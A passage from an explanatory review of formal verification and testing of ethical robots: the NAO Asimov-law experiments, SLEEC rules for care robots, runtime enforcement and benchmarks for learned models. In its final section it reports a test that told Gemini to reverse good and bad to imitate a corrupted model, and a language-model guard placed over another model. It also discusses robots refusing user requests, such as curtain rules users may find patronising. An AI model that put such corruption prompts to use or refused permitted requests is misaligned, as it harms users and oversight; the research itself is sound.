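| Obedience | stays still | A (ordered) | went to A |
| Rescue | walks to A | B (its own) | intercepted, then went to B |
| Rescue despite an order | walks to A | A (ordered) | intercepted, then went to A |
| Rescue with tie-breaker | walks to A | B (its own) | intercepted closer to A, then went to B |

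The robot did what the laws require in every case. Each demonstration was a single run, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several with the same settings. They report no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the system can work but not how often it does. None of them gave the robot two stand-ins to save, the situation that made the e-puck dither.

In the first rescue, the simulator's estimates of the robots' walking times were wrong. The robot approached the stand-in from the side instead of meeting it on its path, and the robot's target kept shifting as it replanned. The rescue still worked because the stand-in stopped as soon as the robot came within 0.5 metres. In the last demonstration, the robot's plan included more waiting time, which made up for some of the error, and the robot met the stand-in on its path.

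The slow pace also helped. The robot walked at about 4 cm per second and the stand-in at about 2 cm per second, so the stand-in needed 25 seconds to cross the 0.5-metre safety margin around the danger zone. In that time, the robot could revise its plan about 25 times.

### Feeding the module every input

To verify the decision module, the researchers replaced the simulator, the planner and the rest of the world with a verification environment, a program that supplies the module with random inputs. In earlier work on this method, Dennis and colleagues explain that the model checker branches whenever the program calls for a random number, so it explores every possible value.

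In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a robot with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. The environment supplies all four combinations of obstacle and path, each present or absent. If the rules have the wrong priority, the robot stops correctly when it detects only an obstacle but drives on when it detects both. A tester who tried each input separately would miss this error.

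The meaning of a proof depends on what can vary in the environment. In the mid-air scenario for ETHAN, the aircraft program, each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis describes two other environments for the same program. One used unnamed plans with every combination of violations, to check that the agent always chose the least unethical plan. The other used fixed plans but varied which were available, to check that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.

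The NAO environment resembled the one with unnamed plans. For each pair of options, it supplied every possible result of each comparison, such as "option 1 is safer for the human", "option 2 is safer" or "neither is safer". It also varied whether the module believed that the person was close to danger. Bremner and colleagues then checked one property for each law:

- If the module chooses an option, the alternative is not safer for the human.
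- If the alternative was more obedient, it was also more dangerous for the human.
- If the alternative was safer for the robot, it was either less obedient or more dangerous for the human.

With two options, all three properties held. With three, the model became too large, and the team stopped the check after a week. It succeeded only when they made assumptions about how the comparisons fit together, mainly that they were transitive:

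| Options | Assumption | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none | unknown | abandoned after a week |
| 3 | comparisons are transitive | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

A rough count shows how much one extra option increases the number of combinations. Each pair of options has 54, because each of the three distance comparisons has three possible results and the tie-breaker has two. The belief about whether the person is close to danger doubles the total, so two options give 108 combinations. Three options form three pairs and give 54 × 54 × 54 × 2, or 314,928. Five options form ten pairs and give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

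### Ruling out circles

Transitivity means that if option 1 beats option 2, and option 2 beats option 3, then option 1 beats option 3. Without this assumption, the environment also generates cycles in which option 3 beats option 1. In such a cycle, no option beats all the others, so the module chooses nothing.

A module that never chose anything would satisfy all three properties in the list above, so Bremner and colleagues also checked that the module eventually selects an option. The model checker quickly found a counterexample when circles were possible. Once the team had ruled circles out, the checker proved the property in about three days.

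Circles should not occur on the real robot, because its comparisons use measured distances and times. If one position is closer to danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof in their paper's supplement that the complete ranking is transitive too.

The thresholds do not interfere with this, because they treat any distance above 1.5 metres as exactly 1.5 metres. Counting distances as equal when they differ by less than 10 cm could cause trouble, however. 1.00 metres would equal 1.08, and 1.08 would equal 1.16, but 1.00 would not equal 1.16. Where distances counted as equal, the comparison of danger to the robot could then favour the options in the opposite order to the distance comparison, creating a cycle.

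The informal proof also assumes that no two options have exactly the same distance or time. A tie on one comparison is harmless in practice, because the module moves on to the next. But if the two best options tied on every comparison, the module would have no single best option and would choose nothing. Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work.

### How much the proof covers

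Bremner and colleagues argue that three options are enough for the proof because the planner generates three. But those are added to the options the robot already has, and the module compared five in the rescue demonstrations, so the proof doesn't directly cover the choice that saved the stand-in.

A short argument by hand fills most of this gap. The module selects an option only if it beats every other option in a one-to-one comparison. Each law's property is also about a pair of options, so adding more options cannot make it false. Whether the code handles a list of five options correctly remains open.

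The proof and the demonstrations also used different settings. The verified version of the module has an order to follow and uses tie-breakers, but the first four demonstrations ran without tie-breakers, and in the fifth the robot had no order. The difference is small because the versions share most of their rules, though one more demonstration with both an order and tie-breakers would have removed it.

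The thresholds are a larger omission. The environment supplies the result of each comparison directly, so the proof never involves a distance. The proof would still hold with a threshold of 0.4 metres, or if a programming mistake made the robot treat smaller distances as safer. The demonstrations are better evidence here because they used the real distance calculations, and a reversed comparison would probably have sent the robot the wrong way.

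The model checker also ran an automatic Java translation of the Python rules, so a translation error could affect every proof. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a model checker that works directly on Python.

In the meantime, the recorder's logs could provide an easier check. They include the result of each comparison and the option the robot chose, so engineers could feed the same results into the Java version and see whether it makes the same choice. This would link the two methods more closely than the demonstrations alone, and it could use logs from both failed and successful runs.

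### Checking assumptions while the robot runs

Limiting the environment's inputs makes a proof faster, but the proof doesn't cover the inputs that the researchers excluded. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) propose writing the assumptions about the environment once, in a notation for permitted sequences of events. A tool then uses this description to generate both the verification environment and a monitor that checks the assumptions while the system runs.

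They tested the idea on a simple cruise control program. They checked whether, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it always eventually either believes this again or brakes. With no assumptions, the check covered 949 states and took about 19 minutes. The researchers then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. This reduced the check to 355 states and less than five minutes.

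Next, they changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would prevent the car from braking, but it was still true if drivers were assumed never to do this. In a motorway simulation, where the driver could accelerate at any time and cause a crash, the monitor reported a violation as soon as the driver broke this assumption.

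A report at that moment may come too late to prevent a crash. Ferrando and colleagues suggest using monitors during testing, so that engineers can correct the assumptions and repeat the proof. After deployment, a violation could trigger a fail-safe mode or a handover to a person. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that if development-time and runtime assurance are kept separate, the assurance arguments cannot adapt when a system changes.

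Bremner and colleagues mention this kind of monitoring as a way to check the assumptions behind their three-option proof. On the NAO, a monitor could read each set of comparisons and report any circular ranking or complete tie. It would probably report little, since circular rankings should arise only from a programming error.

Monitoring the simulator's assumptions would be more useful. The cameras already record where the stand-in goes, so a monitor could compare the stand-in's path with the one predicted a few seconds earlier. A large difference would mean that the predictions were wrong, even though the module was choosing correctly between them.

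### What a trial with people could add

The stand-in behaved almost exactly as the simulator assumed. It walked in a straight line to an object, had no information about the danger, and stopped when the robot came close. A trial with people would test these assumptions together.

The robot might fail simply because people move too fast. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves 50 times as fast as the stand-in and would cross the 0.5-metre safety margin in half a second, before the robot had made its next decision. People also change direction and stop to look at things.

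Pausing could be a particular problem because the robot infers a destination from movement and so classifies a stationary person as safe. After each rescue, it walked to its own goal once the stand-in had stopped. A person might wait for the robot to leave and then carry on towards A. The robot would detect the movement but might no longer be close enough to intercept.

The robot could also cause harm itself. The module measures danger only by a person's distance from a dangerous object, so a plan that makes someone trip over the small robot can still get a perfect safety score. The low-level software tries to keep the robot 0.5 metres away from people, and a trial would show whether this is enough when someone is walking quickly and not looking down. Every option is a place to walk to, so the module can never choose to call out a warning, which might work better than blocking the person's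 way.

Some people may knowingly approach the danger for a good reason, such as switching off a faulty machine. If they told the robot to move aside, it would refuse whenever it predicted that obeying would put them at risk, because the first law outranks the second. Bremner and colleagues list free will and dignity among the values that ethical robots may need to consider, but Asimov's laws include neither.

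Researchers could run such a trial safely by making the danger exist only in the robot's software, like the e-puck's hole. They could ask some volunteers to fetch an object from A without mentioning the danger, and warn others of the danger but give them a reason to go there anyway. With the first group, they could measure how often the robot stops someone. They could interview the second group to learn whether people regard the same behaviour as help or interference.

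## Care robots: checking social, legal and ethical rules

Asimov's laws were only a test case for the NAO. Care-robot researchers try to write down norms that people might expect a carer to follow, which they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has a trigger, a required response and often exceptions. This fixed form lets software check whether the rules contradict each other and whether a robot's design obeys them.

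### The curtain rule

The standard example comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, who worked with the case of a robot that helps people dress. In simplified form, it is:

```
when    the user asks for open curtains
then    open the curtains
unless  the user is undressed
        then keep them closed and explain why
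unless  the user is highly distressed
        then open the curtains
```

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated this rule into logic. The exceptions are nested, so each one matters only if all the earlier ones apply. For example, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains whether or not the user is distressed.

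The word "unless" is difficult to interpret. If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she attends whenever she is somewhere else. The sentence suggests that she stays away when she is in Rome, but a speaker could add, without contradiction, that she might join remotely from there. Troquard and colleagues therefore treat "unless" as only lifting the original duty. If the robot should do something else instead, the rule's writers have to add that separately.

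*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter version of the rule as an example, in which the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. Under the paper's definitions, a robot that opens the curtains while the user is underdressed still obeys this rule, because the exception removes the duty to open them but does not forbid opening them.

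Another problem with the short version is that it depends on whether the user is dressed when they make the request. If someone asks while dressed and starts undressing ten minutes later, the robot must still open the curtains before the half-hour is up.

Words such as "distressed" are also hard to reduce to yes or no. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This fits the wording of the rule better, but someone still has to decide how much distress outweighs a given degree of undress.

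### From dignity to a rule

Townsend and colleagues begin with principles such as dignity and autonomy. They match these to the robot's capabilities, write simple rules, and then look for concerns the rules overlook and norms that conflict. Each round can add exceptions. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users all take part, because a single principle can have very different practical consequences. For an adult in care, respecting dignity might mean using their preferred title, keeping their personal information confidential, letting them make their own tea or helping them put on religious garments. It might also mean leaving doors open so they can move around easily, which could conflict with their privacy.

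Townsend and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept. They think discussion with the people concerned gives the rules legitimacy, but they don't assume it will settle every disagreement, and it may expose deeper ones.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) examines one such conflict more closely, using a hypothetical care robot whose user does not want to take their medication. Obeying the user respects their autonomy but may allow harm, and the right balance depends partly on how urgent the medicine is. People make this choice in advance and write it, with exceptions, into the rules the robot follows. The paper offers a way to map the decision but does not claim that any particular choice is morally correct.

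*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process that runs from principles to a finished robot. The developers list the robot's capabilities, write the rules, check them against each other, build them into the robot and verify that its design obeys them. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

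Their running example is ALMI, a project that used a wheeled robot with an arm to support someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot helps the person cook pasta and calls for help if they fall or there is a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these two tasks.

The robot's capabilities and its rules affect each other. A camera that can detect a fall raises privacy questions, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell needs a way to summon help. Abstract principles also have to be tied to something the robot can measure. For autonomy, ALMI's rules use the person's assent to an emergency call, which the robot detects through voice recognition. If the people involved can't agree on the rules, or a necessary capability is too expensive, the developers should cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider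 this a good outcome because it prevents the release of a robot that might violate people's norms.

### Two rules that ALMI could not both obey

ALMI's emergency rules, in simplified form, were:

```
R2  when    the smoke alarm sounds
    then    call emergency support within 2 minutes

R3  when    a person is on the floor
    then    call emergency support within 4 minutes
    unless  the person does not assent
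            then make no such call for 4 minutes
```

Each rule is reasonable, but in some situations the robot has to break one of them:

1. At minute 0, the robot finds the person on the floor, and they refuse help. R3 forbids a call until minute 4.
2. At minute 1, the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call by minute 3.
3. The ban covers the whole period in which the robot could make the required call. If the robot calls, it breaks R3, and if it waits, it breaks R2.

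With a four-minute ban, the conflict is unavoidable if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. (The paper's table gives the ban as four minutes and its text as three, but the example above is a conflict either way.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has at least a minute left to make the call that R2 requires. This removes the conflict but weakens the norm that R3 was meant to express, because the robot can now call an ambulance 61 seconds after someone has refused one without breaking the rule. If the smoke alarm sounds right after the refusal, the robot must also wait nearly a minute while the house may be on fire. An exception for smoke would arguably have been better, because it would have removed the conflict and left the person's refusal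 in force at other times. Their description of the working robot does give the smoke alarm priority, although the revised rule does not mention it.

R3 also wrongly prevented the robot from calling help for an unconscious person, who needed it most but could not assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limited the rule to people who are responsive. The robot needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

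### How the checks work

Two kinds of tool can find these faults. The first translates the rules into a timed formal language and uses a model checker called FDR to compare them in pairs. This check finds the conflict between R2 and R3. The second, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for possible histories, meaning sequences of events and sensor values over time. Feng and colleagues use it to look for several kinds of problem:

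| Problem | The tool searches for a history that | There is a problem if it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | triggers the rule and obeys all the rules | none |
| Redundancy | breaks the rule and obeys all the others | none |
| Too restrictive | includes a wanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | none |
| Insufficient | includes an unwanted behaviour and obeys all the rules | one |

Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second rule requires it to send a signal as soon as it gets the request, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The first rule is redundant, because a robot that obeys the other two will always obey it as well. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

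The conflict search in the table finds only rules that can never apply without a violation. R2 and R3 are usually compatible, so the tool must also search for situations, such as a refusal followed by smoke, in which every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues' search does not cover every conflict of this kind, so some may exist even when it finds none.

The last two checks in the table depend on people listing wanted and unwanted behaviours. For example, the tool will find the gap in the short curtain rule only if someone lists "the curtains open while the user is undressed" as unwanted.

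Feng and colleagues tried their method on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot and a drone that detects tree diseases. The rules' authors were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the tool still found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, eight redundant rules and two cases where the rules were too restrictive. It also found 38 unwanted behaviours that the rules allowed, and six more that the group decided were not real problems. The analysis took less than a minute per system. (The genuine problems in the results table add up to 68, while the abstract gives 62.)

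More than half of the genuine problems were therefore gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. Deciding what counted as a gap took judgement, and the group debated, for example, whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. All eight people were co-authors of the study, although they worked separately from those who had built the tool. Their judgements show that the method produces useful questions for experts who already know it.

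### A design that responds too late

The rules must be consistent, and the robot's design must also follow them. To check the design, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool translates the diagram and the rules into the same timed formal language, and a model checker searches for any behaviour of the design that breaks a rule.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of ALMI whose engineers mistakenly gave finishing the current task priority over an emergency. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the robot has told the person that it is mealtime and has gone to fetch the ingredients. The rest of it amounts to this:

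| Minutes after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects a person on the floor but carries on fetching |
| 3 | The robot abandons the fetching |
| 5 | The person assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

The robot makes the call after five minutes, but R3 allows only four. It spends three minutes fetching, and two more pass before the person assents. If the robot had stopped fetching at once, the same conversation would have led to a call after two minutes. The engineers would need to change the priority and might also want to limit how long the robot waits for an answer.

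This kind of mistake would be easy to miss in a demonstration, because the robot eventually does everything right. A test would expose it only if the person fell while the robot was busy. The project's video shows the robot helping after a simulated fall, and the engineers could repeat that test during a cooking task to see whether the real robot meets the same time limit. This would also test fall detection, which the formal check doesn't cover. Its four minutes begin when the robot detects the person, so a robot that never noticed the fall would break no rule.

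Other tools can turn a verified RoboChart model into code for a simulator or a robot. This could avoid the problem in the e-puck study, where the robot ran a different program from the one the researchers had verified.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, apply the rules while the robot is operating. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, is a separate program that reads the robot's sensors, works out which rules apply and sends the robot the tasks they require. These tasks override the robot's existing plan. The program tries to prevent violations, whereas an assertion monitor only reports them. Developers can also replace the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

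The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it would help patients with diabetes follow their diet and exercise programmes. One rule covers pauses during training:

```
if      the patient is not exercising
then    show the next exercise after 1 minute
unless  the patient did too few repetitions
        then encourage them
unless  the robot has already encouraged them
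        then ask on the screen how to continue
unless  the exercises have caused a physical problem
        then suspend the session and alert the nurse
```

De Sanctis and colleagues use the same nested reading as Troquard and colleagues, so the robot alerts the nurse only if the patient has both done too few repetitions and already had encouragement. They chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session unnecessarily, and they say other software should deal with severe problems. But under this rule, a patient who finishes every repetition and hurts a shoulder on the last one would still see the next exercise a minute later. A separate rule for the physical problem would avoid this.

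### What four experts changed

To check the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics, one at a time, and revised the rules as they went. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC rules. They found the rules generally clear and correct but suggested several changes:

- The rule for starting a training session originally ended with an exception for physical discomfort. After comments from two experts, it covered a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot now has to ask before keeping the door open.
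- One expert proposed two extra rules for what happens after the patient answers, and another helped to remove inconsistencies.
- The experts also added a rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. The robot should encourage them, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One regarded it as a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the one expert. The disagreement affected only the principle attached to the rule, so the robot would behave the same either way.

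A nurse or a patient might have asked different questions. Tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar, for example, so they might have wanted the robot to check the patient's glucose before offering encouragement. The robot can get this reading through the patient's smartwatch.

The revised door rule, as printed, also contains a mistake. Its last exception makes the robot do nothing if it has *not* yet asked for permission. Since the last exception overrides the ones before it, the robot would never ask. The "not" is presumably a slip, and the version in the software may be correct.

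### 750 tests and one robot

De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 tests with random combinations of invented conditions, such as "the room is too warm" or "the patient is asleep". A small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, supplied the conditions and recorded the tasks the system returned. The system chose the expected response every time.

This is good evidence that the software applies the rules as written. The tests do not fully support De Sanctis and colleagues' conclusion that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The team derived the expected responses from the same rules, so a misplaced "not" or a badly ordered exception would have made the expected and actual responses wrong in the same way. The tests also bypassed the robot's perception, so they do not show what happens if it mistakes an awake patient for a sleeping one.

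The enforcement program added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, and never more than 104, between a change in conditions and the robot's instructions. About 44 milliseconds of the average was processing time in the component that decides what the robot must do, although evaluating the rules themselves took less than 2 milliseconds. A delay of a tenth of a second should not matter for greeting a patient or delivering a meal.

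In 5,500 further tests with artificial rules, doubling the number of conditions and exceptions roughly quadrupled the evaluation time. This growth is unlikely to be a problem soon, because evaluation took about 15 milliseconds for rule sets about the size of the largest published one the researchers considered.

The researchers also demonstrated the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot showed an exercise and, when the rule required it, asked the user how to continue. The prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest at the start of the rule. The demonstration showed that the program can control a real humanoid robot, but it covered only one of the nine rules.

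### Can experts use the tools?

Lawyers and ethicists are unlikely to understand a model checker's raw output, which may be little more than a list of event names and clock ticks. Two studies tested ways to make it clearer.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) first collected complaints from eight people who had used the original tool. Users had to guess where they had made typing errors, and the reports listed every sensor value at every moment, most of them irrelevant. A new version points out errors and shows only the values that matter for a conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then tried both versions on different cases.

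Their average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell from 3.7 to 2.1, apparently in minutes, and their average time for a gap in the rules fell from 5.0 to 2.4. Everyone was faster with the new version, but individuals also differed widely. On the ALMI conflict, the doctor needed 1.5 minutes with the old version, less than either of the two people who used the new one.

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a large language model to explain each conflict in plain English and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to fix four planted conflicts. Each group fixed all four with the language model, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25, but only two without it. Both groups used the language model first, then worked without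 it on a different system. Practice should have helped them in the second task, but tiredness may have slowed them down.

Both studies measured how quickly people removed problems, but neither tested whether the repaired rules were better. People can remove a conflict by deleting a rule, or by making the robot respect a refusal for one minute instead of four. A stronger study would ask people who had not seen the repairs to judge whether the new rules still expressed the original norms.

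### Do the people in care accept the robot's conduct?

A rule that an ethicist finds clear and consistent may still seem patronising to the person who lives with the robot, so judging whether it is acceptable also requires evidence from users. For example, someone who likes morning light and has no neighbours might resent a robot that refuses to open the curtains until they are dressed. Users and carers in Barcelona gave valuable help in choosing ALMI's tasks, but that doesn't show how they would feel about living with the rules. Neither De Sanctis and colleagues nor the studies of the debugging tools report a trial in which patients or residents experienced a robot that follows SLEEC rules and judged its behaviour.

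A trial could begin with low-risk rules, such as those about curtains, reminders and privacy. Residents could live with the robot for a few weeks while researchers record each time a resident objects, repeats a request or finds a way around a refusal. The researchers could then use interviews to find out whether the rule was wrong, the robot had misjudged the situation, or the resident disliked a rule that they still considered fair. Relatives and care staff might give different answers, so the researchers would need to report each group's answers separately.

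The researchers should not assume that people who obey a robot accept its rules. In the Robot House, people did most of what a visibly faulty robot asked, although they trusted it less. A resident who gets dressed because the robot won't open the curtains may have given up arguing without approving of the rule.

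## Robots driven by learned models: what can still be checked

The rules for ALMI and the NAO fit on a page or two, so engineers could read them and translate them for a model checker. Many newer robots have no such rules. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a vision-language model from Google DeepMind, a neural network that takes in images and text and responds in text. The model talks to people, plans the steps of a task and hands each movement to a second network that controls the robot's body. Both networks learned their behaviour through training, and nobody wrote it down as rules.

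### No rules to explore

Agent JPF could check the e-puck's consequence engine because it had only 65,536 combinations of inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, and a robot's camera produces far larger images in colour. Looking inside the neural network is not much help, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers and has no variable called "undressed" that a formula could refer to.

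Specialised tools can verify some neural networks. They take a range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photo by a slight change in brightness, and calculate whether any of those inputs could change the output. Farrell and colleagues call this an active field but say the tools still scale poorly to large networks and can express only some kinds of property. Even stating the property can be difficult, because nobody knows how to define one of their examples, "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate", in terms of pixels.

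Two sentences with the same meaning may lead to different actions because they are different inputs to the network. Further training changes the network's weights, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

Model checkers and theorem provers can still treat the network as a component that might produce any output. If a property holds for every possible output, it doesn't matter how the network computes its output. For such a property to hold, the robot needs another component that can overrule the network.

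### A guard that can stop the robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a component for the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot programmed to carry out inspections like those at a nuclear site. One subsystem drives the robot, and a separate guard can stop it. The design allows neural networks in the driving subsystem, although the prototype used a conventional route planner.

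The researchers chose one requirement: if the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The guard is a BDI agent with a single plan:

```
when  too_close
then  stop_moving
      add the belief "stopped"
```

A second program, the interceptor, sits between the route planner and the wheels. It amounts to this:

```
when a stop message arrives:
    stop_requested = message
when a velocity command arrives:
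    if stop_requested   send zero velocity
    else                send the command unchanged
```

Benjumea and colleagues combined four checks:

| Part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard's decision | Agent JPF | eventually believes it has stopped |
| Interceptor | proof in Dafny | sends only zero velocity during a stop request |
| Whole robot | Gazebo simulation | guard intervened several times |
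| Whole robot | laboratory tests | stopped for every obstacle within the limit |

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. The programmer states what each piece of code must do, and the prover tries to show that it does this for all inputs. Here the proof covers every possible velocity command, so it would still hold if a neural network issued the commands.

In the simulation, the robot had to visit three points in a nuclear waste store and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers had to adjust the route planner, and the guard still had to intervene afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. They do not say how many tests they ran, and there was no user trial.

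### What the guarantee depends on

The formula for the guard was:

```
G ( B too_close  =>  F B stopped )
```

The requirement specifies "immediately", but the formula only requires "eventually", because Agent JPF could not express a deadline. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover the remaining 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The agent also adds the belief `stopped` itself, right after sending the stop command. The wheels could still be turning at that point, so at best the check shows that the agent sends the command.

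The check may show even less, because in the published listing, the program that supplies the agent's inputs randomly generates `stopped` but never `too_close`. If the complete program is the same, the agent never believes that it is too close, and the formula is trivially true, like the one about unready people in the BERT 2 study. Anyone could test this by deleting the agent's only plan and running the check again. If the formula still held, the original result would be no evidence that the plan works.

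The Dafny proof is more informative, but it applies to a model of the interceptor, whose real code is in Python. The model and the code may also differ in how a stop ends. Benjumea and colleagues write that the robot moves again once no new stop signals arrive, whereas in the Dafny model a stop lasts until a message cancels it. The proof therefore does not cover the moment when the real robot starts moving again.

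The planner and the guard ran on the same computer and used the same laser scanner, so one faulty reading could cause errors in both. The researchers plan to give the final version separate hardware and sensors. They also note that stopping is not always safe, since the robot might stop beside a hazard.

Still, the laboratory tests cover much of what the proofs leave out, and a guard like this seems a sensible way to enforce a minimum distance. A guard for the curtain rule would be much harder to build. A laser can measure 5 cm, but detecting whether someone is undressed would probably take a camera and another neural network. Programs that enforce written norms while a robot runs also depend on perception.

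### Asking the model what is undesirable

Another option is to test the learned model's own judgement. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Most questions give the model a situation and an instruction, and the model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The researchers chose "undesirable" because it covers people's preferences as well as injuries, so the benchmark partly tests norms.

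Many of the questions began as ordinary photos of homes and offices:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposed a change to the photo, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator made the change.
3. Gemini wrote a context and several instructions. In one example, a curious child is watching a recycling robot, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish.
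4. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

Other questions came from injury reports from American hospitals and from science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability varies between people, so a different group of voters might have produced different labels.

They then tested whether written rules, which they call a constitution, improved Gemini's answers. In a second set of runs, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, to imitate a model that someone had corrupted. These are some of the scores, where guessing would give about 50%:

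| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "You Decide" (one line) | 76.1% | 29.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The study's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, those 128 rules improved on having no constitution by only about four points. Some of that improvement may come from a difference in the question, because the model without a constitution had to identify undesirable instructions, while the others had to identify instructions that violated the constitution. The 128 rules were also the best of 339 constitutions the researchers compared on the same benchmark, so their score is probably a little too high.

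The other rows show how much wording matters. "You Decide" lowered the normal score by 7.5 points. A language model wrote the amendments by generating cases that broke a rule, then rewriting the rule to handle them. The amendments improved some constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse.

The benchmark may also share errors with a model it tests, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote many of the questions, generated the rules and then took the test. Human votes can correct Gemini's answers, but they can't add a danger that it never generated. The hospital reports help because they describe real accidents.

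A learned model can misinterpret even a good rule. In a live demonstration, the model classified a banana as a fragile item and cutting it as a violation of its constitution. A model checker would find no contradiction in a rule about fragile items, and a person would be unlikely to think of adding an exception for fruit.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried using a vision-language model as a guard over another model. In a test of seven harmful driving commands, such as one to ignore a stop sign, the guard caught all seven with the best prompts and five with no constitution or special prompts. The test had no harmless commands, so a guard that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

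### From answers to conduct

The benchmark samples a model's answers to questions that someone has already framed. A robot in a room with people gets no prompt to look for a problem, so it has to notice the child on its own before it can judge whether to crush the rubbish.

A second version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), focuses on physical safety and suggests that noticing danger is a large part of the difficulty. Five people rated each written scenario and video, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much. Removing them makes sense for injuries, but a test of norms built the same way would exclude the contested cases, which may matter most.

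Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. With videos instead of text, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude. In another test, the models had to point to objects that a particular robot could safely handle, given limits such as a maximum load. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

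Those were the leading models of September 2025. With just 200 extra training examples, the researchers brought another model's violation rate below that of every leading model, so such scores can quickly go out of date. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close.

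Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. This comes closer to testing how a robot behaves, but it is still a test of the model. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that such a test does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

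Google DeepMind doesn't treat such results as a safety guarantee either. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops the robot near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including in healthcare, which seems to exclude much of what care robots are for.

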